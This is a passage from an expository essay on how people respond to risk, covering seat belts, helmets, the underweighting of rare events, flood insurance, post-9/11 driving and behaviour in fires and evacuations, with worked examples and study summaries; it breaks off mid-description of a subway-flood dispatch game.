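|---|---|---|
| Between states as well as over time | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Within each state over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
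| Using only changes in belt use that the laws caused | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

The first row seems to confirm risk compensation, but it also implies that seat belts kill the people who wear them. Cohen and Einav attribute this to people being more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. To avoid this bias, they used the seat belt laws, whose timing depended mostly on politics. They think the same bias probably misled Garbacz, who had come to accept risk compensation by the early 1990s after finding positive associations with belt use.

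The fall in deaths inside cars is strong evidence against a full offset, and so against risk homeostasis. A partial offset is harder to rule out. If belt use rose from 68% to 90%, the margin of error in the last row covers anything from 7% fewer to 6% more deaths outside cars. Drivers like the one in the example would cause about 9% more, which is outside that range, but an offset half as large could easily go undetected. A second version of the estimate, which assumes a straight-line relationship, was slightly positive and also not statistically significant.

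When Cohen and Einav analysed seat belt laws directly instead of belt use, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars in one model but not in another. This result remains unexplained.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the study and extended it to 2019. It found that primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most of its estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but in three of the four models that gave populous states more weight, moving from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more of these deaths. This is some evidence of a partial offset, although researchers who try many models can expect a few positive results by chance.

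### Bicycle helmets

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. They judged that 18 didn't support risk compensation, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. The studies measured such different things, from speed to drinking, that the reviewers couldn't combine them into one effect size.

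Ten of the studies suggested that helmeted cyclists behave more safely. In an American study of crashes, for example, the odds of being at fault were 52% lower for helmet wearers. These findings are weak evidence against risk compensation, because careful people are more likely to buy helmets. A careful cyclist might take slightly more risks with a helmet than without one and still ride more safely than other cyclists. *Examining the Effects of Motorcyclist Risk Behavior and Protective Behavior* similarly treats the lower crash rate of motorcyclists who wear protective gear as mainly a sign that they are cautious riders.

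Comparing the same person with and without a helmet avoids this problem, but only three of the studies did so. Esmaeilikia and colleagues considered these the best evidence and counted all three against risk compensation. In one, a Norwegian experiment, cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while cyclists who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed either way.

The reviewers didn't count this as support because they defined risk compensation narrowly, as a cyclist who doesn't usually wear a helmet taking more risks when wearing one. But the rational driver's formula also implies that someone who loses protection should slow down. By that standard the Norwegian result is mixed, because the helmet wearers adjusted as the theory predicts and the others didn't.

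### Why a partial offset doesn't prove rationality

A driver can compensate for a seat belt without weighing the value of time against the chance of dying. Suppose that a second driver speeds up until the road starts to feel dangerous, much as in the zero-risk theory of safety margins, and that this sense of danger grows with the square of the speed and is 37% lower with a belt. This driver will also go 26% faster with a belt, exactly like the maximiser.

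Several findings suggest that people adjust more when they can feel a change in safety. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) cites research which found that people drove faster and closer to the car in front if their own car had anti-lock brakes, and had no fewer accidents per hour. Drivers can feel the difference when they brake, but they don't notice an energy-absorbing steering column until they crash. That might explain why the evidence for compensation is stronger for brakes than for the rules Peltzman studied.

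Road deaths in Sweden fell sharply when the country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, then returned to their earlier trend within about two years. Wilde suggested that drivers took more care while the roads felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to the change. A maximiser with accurate beliefs would also take more care if the roads were more dangerous, but the fall in deaths suggests that drivers more than offset the extra danger.

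### When a less safe environment leaves people better off

The philosophers Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz show that if people compensate for changes in danger and also misjudge risk, making an environment less safe can leave them better off by their own standards.

In their model, a person chooses a probability p of being harmed. Taking more risk raises the probability of some advantage, such as arriving early, but each extra bit of risk adds less. In their numerical example, the probability of the advantage is α√p, where a higher α means a safer environment, one that offers a better chance of the advantage for the same risk. The person's utility is

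$$u(p) = \alpha\sqrt{p} - p$$

which is highest at p = α²/4. However, the person underestimates risk, so the actual probability of harm is higher than the one they meant to choose. The bias is small when they intend a low risk but grows very quickly as the intended risk approaches 12.5%.

Suppose a regulator lowers α from 0.706 to 0.688, perhaps by making a roundabout narrower:

| | Safer environment | Less safe environment |
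|---|---|---|
| Intended risk of harm | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Actual risk of harm | 24.9% | 13.9% |
| Utility without the bias | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Utility with the bias | 0.103 | 0.117 |

The change would leave a person who judged risk accurately worse off, but it helps a biased person, because a slightly more cautious choice takes them out of the range where they make large mistakes.

People gain from a worse environment only if their response to it reduces the harm from their bias by more than an unbiased person would lose. In the table, the harm from the bias falls by about 0.020, and an unbiased person loses about 0.006. The biased person gains only because the bias rises so steeply with intended risk. An intended risk of 11.8% leads to an actual risk about two percentage points higher, while an intended risk of 12.5% leads to one about twelve points higher. If the bias added two points to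 both, the worse environment would leave that person worse off.

The model proves only that such cases are possible. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz point to a Dutch experiment in which removing the lines at the edge of the road reduced speeding, as intended. But to show that drivers benefited, a researcher would also have to measure how much time they lost and how badly they had misjudged the risk beforehand.

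### Safe and unsafe choices in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to danger when competing. The experiment paired people online as rival companies developing a technology. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

Each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more right away. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum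 faced a 30% risk.

To work out what rational players would do, Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies. A player could always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the opponent's previous move. They looked for an equilibrium, in which neither player would do better by switching strategies.

Suppose your opponent always chooses Unsafe and the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length. If you also always choose Unsafe, you tie and earn 68 units, unless you suffer a setback. If you start with Safe and then copy your opponent, you stay half a step behind, so you win no prize but face no risk, and you earn 16.6 units. When the maximum risk is 90%, the second strategy is better, even though you lose the race.

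| Maximum risk | Expected earnings from always choosing Unsafe | Earnings from staying behind | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 16.6 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 27.2 | 16.6 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 6.8 | 16.6 | 0% | 56% |

At 90% risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy each other, so neither chooses Unsafe. The 338 people in the analysis behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%. They chose Unsafe slightly more often at 10%, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the other groups. The difference was no longer significant once they allowed for nationality and other characteristics.

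Before the race, each person also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice had no significant effect on play, although someone who dislikes risk should choose a safer gamble and then play Safe more often.

The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor. In one model, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In that same model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, and being behind had the expected effect only in more complicated models. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance.

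Copying an opponent can be rational, since the equilibrium strategy at 90% is to do so. The failure to respond to the higher maximum is harder to defend, but few people would work out during a short online game that they should try to lose. Each participant saw only one maximum, so nobody experienced the danger rising or falling. The experiment shows that people don't automatically find the best response to a stated risk, but it provides little evidence of how a driver would react to worse brakes.

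### Separating trade-offs from rules of thumb

The two drivers who respond identically to a seat belt would respond differently to other changes:

| Change | Driver who weighs danger against time | Driver who goes by feel |
|---|---|---|
| A belt halves the chance that a crash is fatal | 26% faster | 26% faster |
| A hidden device does the same, and the driver knows it | 26% faster | No change |
| A device feels reassuring, but the driver knows it does nothing | No change | Faster |
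| Time becomes twice as valuable | 26% faster | No change |

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, came close to testing a device that reassures people without protecting them. They told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. People with the helmet took more risks in a computer task that involved inflating an on-screen balloon. The helmet offered no protection in this task, so a deliberate trade-off can't explain the result. However, this is one of the two supportive studies from the same laboratory, and the participants were not riding bicycles.

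Cohen and Einav found that fewer car occupants died per mile driven when unemployment was high. They suggest that time may be worth more in a boom, which would lead people to drive faster. This is limited evidence that drivers weigh danger against the time they save, because a recession also changes who is on the road.

A stricter test would predict the size of the response. Researchers could estimate a driver's value of time and value of a statistical life from other choices, measure how crash risk rises with speed, and calculate how much faster the driver should go with a given device. They could also ask drivers how dangerous the road feels with and without the device. If drivers changed their speed by the predicted amount even when the road felt just as dangerous, that would be good evidence of a deliberate trade-off.

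## Whether rare dangers get too much or too little weight

Prospect theory's weighting formula implies that people are too careful about rare dangers, yet few American motorists in the 1970s wore seat belts. Part of the explanation is how people learn about a danger. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight in their choices, while people who learn from experience tend to give them too little. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

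*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes a parent and a doctor who disagree about a vaccine. The parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. The doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children without incident. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure.

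### Reading the odds or sampling them

Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of options. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed a payoff drawn at random from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one option to play for real money.

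| Choice | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 points, or lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points, or win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points, or win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The first choice most resembles a physical danger. The gamble has an expected loss of 3.2 points, slightly worse than the certain loss. Most students who read the odds avoided it, and most who sampled took it. In the second and third choices, the samplers gambled less often than the readers, so they weren't simply bolder. In all four choices, the samplers acted as if the rarer outcome mattered less.

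The samplers could have learned the odds accurately, but they typically stopped after about 15 presses across the two buttons. In the first choice, 12 students saw the big loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, only 6 did. These groups are small. Losing 32 points also cost a student just 64 cents, so the experiment is better evidence about how people learn odds than about how they treat the risk of injury.

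### Why most people never meet a rare danger

Suppose a job carries a 1% chance of an accident each time someone does it. The chance of doing it 20 times without an accident is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 0.82$$

Eighty-two percent of workers have no accidents, 17% have one, and 2% have more than one. If they judged the risk only by their own records, those with no accidents would think the job was perfectly safe, and the rest would put the risk at 5% or higher. Their estimates would average 1%, which is the true risk, but most workers would still be too bold.

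The rarer the danger, the more experience people need before they are likely to meet it:

| Danger each time | Never met in 20 exposures | Never met in 100 | Never met in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Fatal dangers make the problem worse, because everyone still alive to choose has survived every exposure so far.

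All of this can happen even when people weigh probabilities normally. A worker with 20 safe days behind them may be wrong about the danger, so their behaviour may show no sign of a safety constraint that they would obey if they knew the odds.

More experience helps people who don't know about a danger, but it doesn't help those who judge the danger from a few remembered cases. A worker who has done a job with a 1% accident risk 500 times has almost certainly had an accident, and probably about five. But if the worker decides by recalling five of those occasions at random, there is a 95% chance that none of them involved an accident. The other 5% of the time, the worker recalls at least one accident in five and treats the job as far more dangerous than it is.

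### What remains when people have seen the true odds

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On the simplest measure, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, much less than the 36 points in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly vanished when both were risky. If the result carries over to roads, experience should affect a pedestrian's decision to cross at all more than their choice between two busy roads.

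When people decided how long to sample, at least one possible outcome never came up in 36% of trials. The psychologists Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people gave rare events too little weight only because, through such sampling error, they had seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the effect goes beyond sampling error.

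Wulff and colleagues tested this by looking only at trials in which the frequencies someone saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. They had enough of these trials to compare six problems, and the gap remained in five. So sampling error is a major cause of the gap but probably not the only one.

Memory may explain the rest. In the original experiment, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%, which suggests that recent outcomes counted for more. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent outcomes, so it would get less weight. But later results are mixed. Of 21 studies, ten found that recent outcomes counted for more, nine found no difference, and two found that early outcomes counted for more.

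The meta-analysis also offers some evidence that people choose rationally. When people had not seen every possible outcome, they chose the option with the higher average payoff in their draws 89% of the time. When they had seen every outcome, they did so 66% of the time. People who read the odds instead chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. The comparison favours people who sampled, because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes the choice easier. Even so, much apparent neglect of rare events is a reasonable choice based on too little evidence.

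### Safety measures that seem to do nothing

Experience can also overturn a cautious first choice. People who choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 usually start with the certain loss, but with feedback after each round, they come to favour the gamble in fewer than five rounds. Similarly, a worker might buy safety goggles after reading the accident figures and stop wearing them after a month without an accident.

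Ido Erev, a psychologist who worked on the original experiment, has studied this reluctance with colleagues. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) asked people to run a simulated computer system for 20 periods. They could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure costing 100 points. In one version, the update cost 10 points. If an update protected the system for one period, it would be worth buying whenever the chance of a failure in that period was above 10%. But at a 20% chance, someone who skipped the update would come out ahead in four periods out of five, so anyone who judged by the usual outcome would learn to skip it.

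Taxing reckless choices can counter this, but only up to a point. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people a safe option, which had the highest expected return, and two risky ones. They then taxed the more attractive risky option. A moderate tax made people safer, but too high a tax made them less safe, possibly because it drove them to the other risky option rather than the safe one. Similarly, workers fined for removing a machine's guard might reach around it instead.

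### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who had information about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, about whether to evacuate, the effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. They think people mistake good luck for resilience.

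People can reasonably relax somewhat after escaping harm. Suppose a homeowner thinks their house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5% chance of damage in a bad storm, or weak, with a 50% chance. Then a bad storm comes and does no damage. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that the house is weak falls from 50% to 34%, so the chance of damage in the next bad storm falls from 27.5% to about 20%.

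But the way a house escapes damage can also be evidence that it is in more danger. Suppose the water stopped just below the doorstep, which happens in 20% of bad storms at a weak house and 2% at a sturdy one. The chance that the house is weak then rises to 91%, and the chance of damage next time to 46%. The house was undamaged in both cases, but here the homeowner should be more worried than before the storm.

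The participants' behaviour in the evacuation study is harder to defend as sensible learning, because they were told the probability of damage. If they believed it, a lucky escape in the past should have made no difference. However, they might reasonably have doubted that a general figure applied to a house that had already survived a storm.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people interpret such escapes. According to their abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later hazards and take more risks. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened have reason to do the opposite. For example, in one county that a disaster narrowly missed,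 homes in flood zones lost 19% of their value compared with homes outside them.

### Flood insurance that homeowners don't buy

Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, and someone who dislikes risk should pay more than that for full insurance. With the typical figures from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, prospect theory implies that the owner would pay about $2,600.

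Many American homeowners won't pay even their expected loss for flood insurance. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, combined housing records with over 70 million federal flood insurance contracts from 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states. In high-risk flood zones, premiums were only about two-thirds of expected payouts, or about $667 for the house in the example, yet over 40% of homeowners had no insurance. Using price rises that Congress imposed on some houses but not others, Wagner estimated that only about half of homeowners would pay as much as their expected payout.

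Lack of money explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Premiums were about 1% of median household income, and people in high-risk zones generally had above-average incomes. The average federal grant to a flooded household was about $4,500, and it would have had to be $54,000 for reliance on government aid to explain why so many homeowners went without insurance. In surveys, homeowners expected federal help to cover about a tenth of the damage, which is roughly what it does cover.

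False belief is a better explanation. Wagner cites surveys in which 60% to 70% of coastal homeowners underestimated their flood risk compared with official models or independent assessments. About 40% of residents in high-risk zones said they were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade. These answers don't rule out underweighting, since a person might accept the official odds and still ignore them, but many people didn't accept those odds.

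Climate denial may be another source of mistaken beliefs. Rahim (2025), in *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say*, reports research linking climate denial to reluctance to buy flood insurance. Insurance and climate experts disputed the connection, and one said there were countless other reasons for not buying it.

The size of the mistake depends heavily on Hurricane Katrina, the worst flood in the data. When Wagner left it out, premiums roughly equalled average payouts. Ignoring Katrina accounts for about 45% of the shortfall between what homeowners would pay and what their insurance was worth. Economists face the same sampling problem as homeowners, because 17 years of claims may contain one great disaster, several or none.

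### Flood insurance that they buy too late

Homeowners buy more flood insurance after a flood. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied purchases across most of the United States. The number of policies per person rose 8% in the year a community flooded and peaked at 9% above its earlier level the year after. If 20 households in 100 had insurance before the flood, about 22 would have it at the peak. The increase then faded, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero.

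One more flood shouldn't change people's minds much if they know their town's history. Gallagher modelled learning with a formula that can give older years less weight. Leaving out the homeowner's starting belief, it is

$$\text{estimated chance of a flood} = \frac{\sum_s m^{\,t-s}\, y_s}{\sum_s m^{\,t-s}}$$

where t is the present year, y_s is 1 if there was a flood in year s and 0 if there wasn't, and m is the share of its weight that each past year keeps as another year goes by. With perfect memory, m is 1. After 50 years of records, a new flood then adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, and it still adds 1.7 points nine years later. If m is 0.8, a new flood adds 20 points at first, but only 2.7 points after nine years. Gallagher found that the model with perfect memory couldn't match both the jump in purchases and the speed at which they fell back.

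Another possible reason, besides forgetting, is that new residents don't know about floods that happened before they arrived. Purchases did fall back faster in communities with growing populations. But if newcomers were the explanation, Gallagher would have expected purchases to rise more after a flood in counties where more people moved in, and they didn't.

Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their insurance purchases by about a third as much as flooded communities did. The increase was just as large when the flooded community had a different flood history from their own, which made its flood less informative about their own risk. This fits availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A change in wealth or prices is a poor explanation, because the flood had cost these households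 nothing and premiums hardly changed.

The fading does not necessarily show that people end up with too little insurance. Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay 30% to 40% more than their expected damage, by the insurance programme's own estimates, whereas Wagner found that premiums in high-risk coastal zones were well below expected payouts. For the house in the example, the premium would be about $1,350 on Gallagher's figures and $667 on Wagner's. A homeowner with plenty of savings might sensibly refuse insurance at $1,350, but almost anyone who dislikes risk should buy it at $667.

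### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) proposed that people especially fear unlikely events that kill many people at once, and that some of those who avoided flying died on the roads. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, he found that 353 more people died in car crashes in the last three months of 2001 than on average in the same months of the previous five years. The attacks killed 266 people aboard the four aircraft.

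The number of added deaths depends on what would have happened without the attacks. Gigerenzer reported that driving increased by 2.9% in those months, but American driving had been growing at about that rate since 1970, so the increase may not have been unusual. Other researchers, who allowed for trends in road deaths, estimated the three-month toll at around 1,000.

Even if the extra deaths were real, national totals can't be used to tell who died. A critique, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, questioned whether Gigerenzer's design could test his hypothesis. An ecological fallacy is an inference about individuals from figures for a group, and in this case the people who gave up flying might not have been the people who crashed. Later regional figures make the hypothesis more plausible, because road deaths rose most where driving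 had increased most, but they don't identify individual travellers either.

The reason people drove is equally uncertain. Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes an essay that blames delays and costs from new airport security for some of the switch from flying to driving. By one estimate it cites, the extra traffic killed 500 or more people a year. If a flight takes three hours from door to door and the drive takes four, an extra 90 minutes at the airport makes driving quicker. Someone who drove to save time wasn't overweighting the chance of a hijacking.

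Those who did fear a hijacking weren't clearly wrong about the odds, since nobody knew in October 2001 whether more attacks would follow. They may also have dreaded dying in a hijacking more than dying in other ways, which would be a preference, not a mistake. The episode is therefore weak evidence that people overweight small probabilities, although it fits the view that a single vivid disaster can change behaviour far from where it happened.

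### Predicting the direction

The experiments and field studies suggest when to expect each kind of error:

| What the person has to go on | Likely response to a rare danger |
|---|---|
| Stated odds of a few per cent and a single decision | Too much weight |
| Stated odds so low that the danger seems not worth thinking about | Too little weight, or none |
| A long run of safe experience | Too little weight |
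| A recent disaster, nearby or on television | A sharp rise in caution that fades over several years |
| An escape that looks like proof of resilience | Less caution |
| An escape that shows how close the harm came | More caution |

The first and third predictions have the best support, though mostly from gambles for small sums. Most of the evidence for the second comes from Slovic and colleagues' farm-management game, in which most players didn't insure against losing the farm. Nobody has established how low a stated probability has to be before people stop overweighting it and start ignoring it. That threshold probably depends on whether the probability is given for one occasion or for a lifetime, as with seat belts.

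A person's knowledge of a danger can also come first from a description and later mostly from experience, as when a home buyer reads the flood map and then lives through several dry years. Wagner notes that homeowners are most likely to buy flood insurance soon after buying the house and often let it lapse the following year. The experiments would predict this pattern, but mortgage lenders are also most likely to insist on insurance at the time of purchase. Comparing cash buyers with mortgage borrowers would help to separate the two explanations.

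## Whether people stay rational in fires and other emergencies

A homeowner can take months to decide about flood insurance, but someone who smells smoke at work may have only minutes, and usually doesn't know where the fire is or how fast it is spreading. If people ever stop weighing danger sensibly, most of us would expect it to happen in an emergency like this, and we usually call it panic.

### Testing for panic

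According to Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, writers mostly use "panic" to mean either extreme and groundless fear or flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. Fear is a poor test of rationality, because a terrified person may still walk quickly to the nearest exit, as a calm person would. Flight that breaks social norms is easier to test for, since investigators can ask witnesses who pushed and who left companions behind.

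By that definition, panic is rare. Quarantelli describes the sociologist Johnson's studies of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a rock concert stampede that killed 11. In both, most people cooperated, and strong emotions didn't lead them to act against their own interests. Mawson (2005) concludes that mass panic is uncommon in combat, air raids and fires, and that people more often help each other.

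The idea that people panic in emergencies survives partly because journalists and survivors use the word so freely, as Fahy, Proulx and Aiman (2011) note in *Panic or not in fire*. Survivors of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster used "panic" to describe their fear and to blame the police, but they also described orderly behaviour, according to the University of Sussex. When a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional nuclear accident, other media reported widespread panic, but a survey later found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme and that nobody had fled.

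Interviews with survivors may overstate how well crowds behaved, because people who trampled someone have good reason not to admit it. But this is unlikely to explain why so many witnesses describe strangers helping them.

Nor does a deadly crush at a door prove that anybody was irrational. Suppose 100 people are in a room that will fill with smoke in 80 seconds. The door lets out one person a second if everyone queues, but only one every two seconds if everyone pushes. Queueing saves 80 people and pushing saves 40. Yet one person who pushes past an orderly queue is almost certain to escape, and one who queues while everyone else pushes will probably die. Each person does better by pushing, whatever the others do. (Experiments have not always found that pushing slows a crowd down, so the example shows only what could happen.)

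Because of these difficulties, some crowd researchers argue that "panic", "irrationality" and "herding" do more harm than good as technical terms. Modellers have represented panic as random movement, as copying others and as pushing, but someone who copies others is not moving at random. "Irrational" is meaningless until the researcher says whose information and goals set the standard. "Herding" implies that people copy each other blindly, but people sometimes avoid the majority. The words also affect safety, because officials who expect panic may delay a warning, and people in emergencies are often already too slow to leave.

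### Leaving the World Trade Center

After an aircraft hit the north tower of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, survivors on floors up to the 76th took a median of three minutes to start leaving, and those on floors 77 to 91 took a median of five. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) based these figures on telephone interviews in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*. Some people waited more than 15 minutes, according to Fire Engineering's *People in Fires*.

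People nearest the damage took longest to leave because debris had trapped some of them and others were helping injured colleagues. The best predictors of delay were the floor people were on, signs such as smoke or damage, and whether they looked for more information. Spending a few minutes finding out what had happened could be worthwhile. At the median survivor's pace of 1.2 floors a minute, the descent from floor 91 took about 76 minutes, so five minutes of questions added little.

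The same few minutes' delay could be fatal in the south tower, which the second aircraft hit about 16 minutes after the first hit the north tower. Someone on floor 90, walking at the north tower's median pace, needed about 11 minutes to get below floor 78, the lowest floor hit, so a six-minute delay would have been too long. The lifts still worked, which helped, and about three-quarters of the people above floor 78 got below the impact area in time. But around 9:00, an announcement told people to return to their offices. Within a minute of the impact, another told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it.

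The people who went back made a disastrous choice, but a reasonable one on the evidence they had. The fire was in a different building, and building staff would normally know more about the danger than office workers. Averill and colleagues left the south tower's upper floors out of their comparison of delays because the people there who waited longest were less likely to survive to be interviewed.

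### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley (1968) describe the best known experiment on delay in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked students to complete a questionnaire, then let visible smoke into the room through a vent and watched for up to six minutes to see whether anyone would report it.

| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
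| One participant | 18 of 24 people (75%) |
| Three participants | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One participant and two actors told not to react | 1 of 10 people (10%) |

If three people decide independently and each has a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

so the groups did far worse than the same people would probably have done alone. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' description of the nine people who sat with the actors and never reported the smoke. They coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but kept working.

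Participants who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many said they thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two said they thought it was a truth gas. If these answers were honest, the participants were mistaken about the smoke and didn't knowingly accept the risk of burning. But after sitting through six minutes of smoke, they also had a reason to give an explanation that made them look sensible.

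### When other people's calm is evidence

It can be rational to stay because others are staying. Suppose you smell smoke and think there is a 20% chance of a fire. Leaving costs you 1 unit of trouble, and staying in a real fire costs 20, so you should leave if the chance of a fire is above 5%. Two other people in the room haven't moved. Someone judging alone would have left by now 75% of the time if there were a fire, and 5% of the time if there weren't. If both people are judging independently, Bayes' rule gives

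$$\frac{P(\text{fire})}{P(\text{no fire})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.25}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 0.017$$

The chance of a fire is then only about 1.7%, and you should stay. However, the answer depends on why the others are sitting still:

| What the other two are doing | Chance of a fire | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both judging independently | 1.7% | Stay |
| One judging, the other copying | 6.2% | Leave |
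| Both waiting for someone else to move | 20% | Leave |

Three people can all stay in a burning room because each mistakes the others' hesitation for a considered opinion. The others' behaviour is sensible evidence, but each person wrongly treats it as independent. This is a natural mistake for someone with limited information, because it is hard to tell from inside the room whether the others have reached their own judgements.

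The same reasoning can make people flee when there is no danger, as happened on London's Oxford Street in 2017, when people mistakenly believed a terrorist attack was under way. Some inferred the threat from seeing others frightened and running, and recent attacks had made them more likely to interpret ambiguous signs as dangerous. Given those attacks, fleeing before checking whether the threat was real was a defensible choice.

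Other people's calm is a much weaker reason to stay once the smoke is thick. If your own evidence puts the chance of a fire at 90%, seeing two independent people sitting calmly should reduce it only to 38%, still far above the 5% at which you should leave. The participants who stayed to the end may have worried about looking foolish, or assumed that the university would keep them safe. Either would help explain why they stayed, but we can't tell from the experiment which it was, or whether they would have stayed in their own office.

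### Choosing an exit in virtual reality

Researchers can control what other people do more precisely if those people are simulated. Lovreglio and colleagues showed participants fairly crowded evacuations in virtual reality, asked them to choose an exit, and estimated how much each feature of an exit affected the choice. On average, participants were less likely to choose an exit if more people were at it, which is the opposite of herding. This is rational, because a long queue takes time to clear.

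In less crowded virtual scenes, people tend to follow others, and they start leaving later if a simulated bystander stays put. Experiments with real crowds fit this pattern, in that volunteers mostly avoided the busiest exit but viewed the majority's choice more favourably when they were unsure about the alternatives. Greater urgency made them less likely to follow the majority. In contrast, when researchers drive ants out of a chamber with a repellent, the ants crowd towards one of two identical exits, a result that some modellers had taken as a guide to human behaviour.

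Virtual reality is good for finding out which information people use, because the experimenter can add a bystander and leave everything else unchanged. It is much less useful for estimating how long people would wait in a real fire, because participants lose nothing by ignoring a virtual fire and abandon nobody by fleeing it. Similarly, a finding that urgency reduces copying applies only to the urgency an experimenter can create, usually with a clock or a small payment. Crowd experiments with volunteers have the same limitation, so agreement between the two methods doesn't show that their results would hold in a real fire.

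### Sending trains through a flooded tunnel

None of these experiments gave people much chance to learn from an accident. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave people that chance in *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*, using a computer game in which 51 members of the public acted as subway dispatchers during a flood. In each round, participants saw the water levels at two stations and had 20 seconds to estimate the level on the track between them and decide whether to let a train through. They then saw the true level.

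Participants played ten episodes of up to ten rounds each. They lost 10 points for stopping a train. If a train was trapped, they lost 50 points and the episode ended. If we consider only one round and ignore any points for a safe journey, a dispatcher loses fewer points on average by letting the train through when the chance of trapping it is below 20%.

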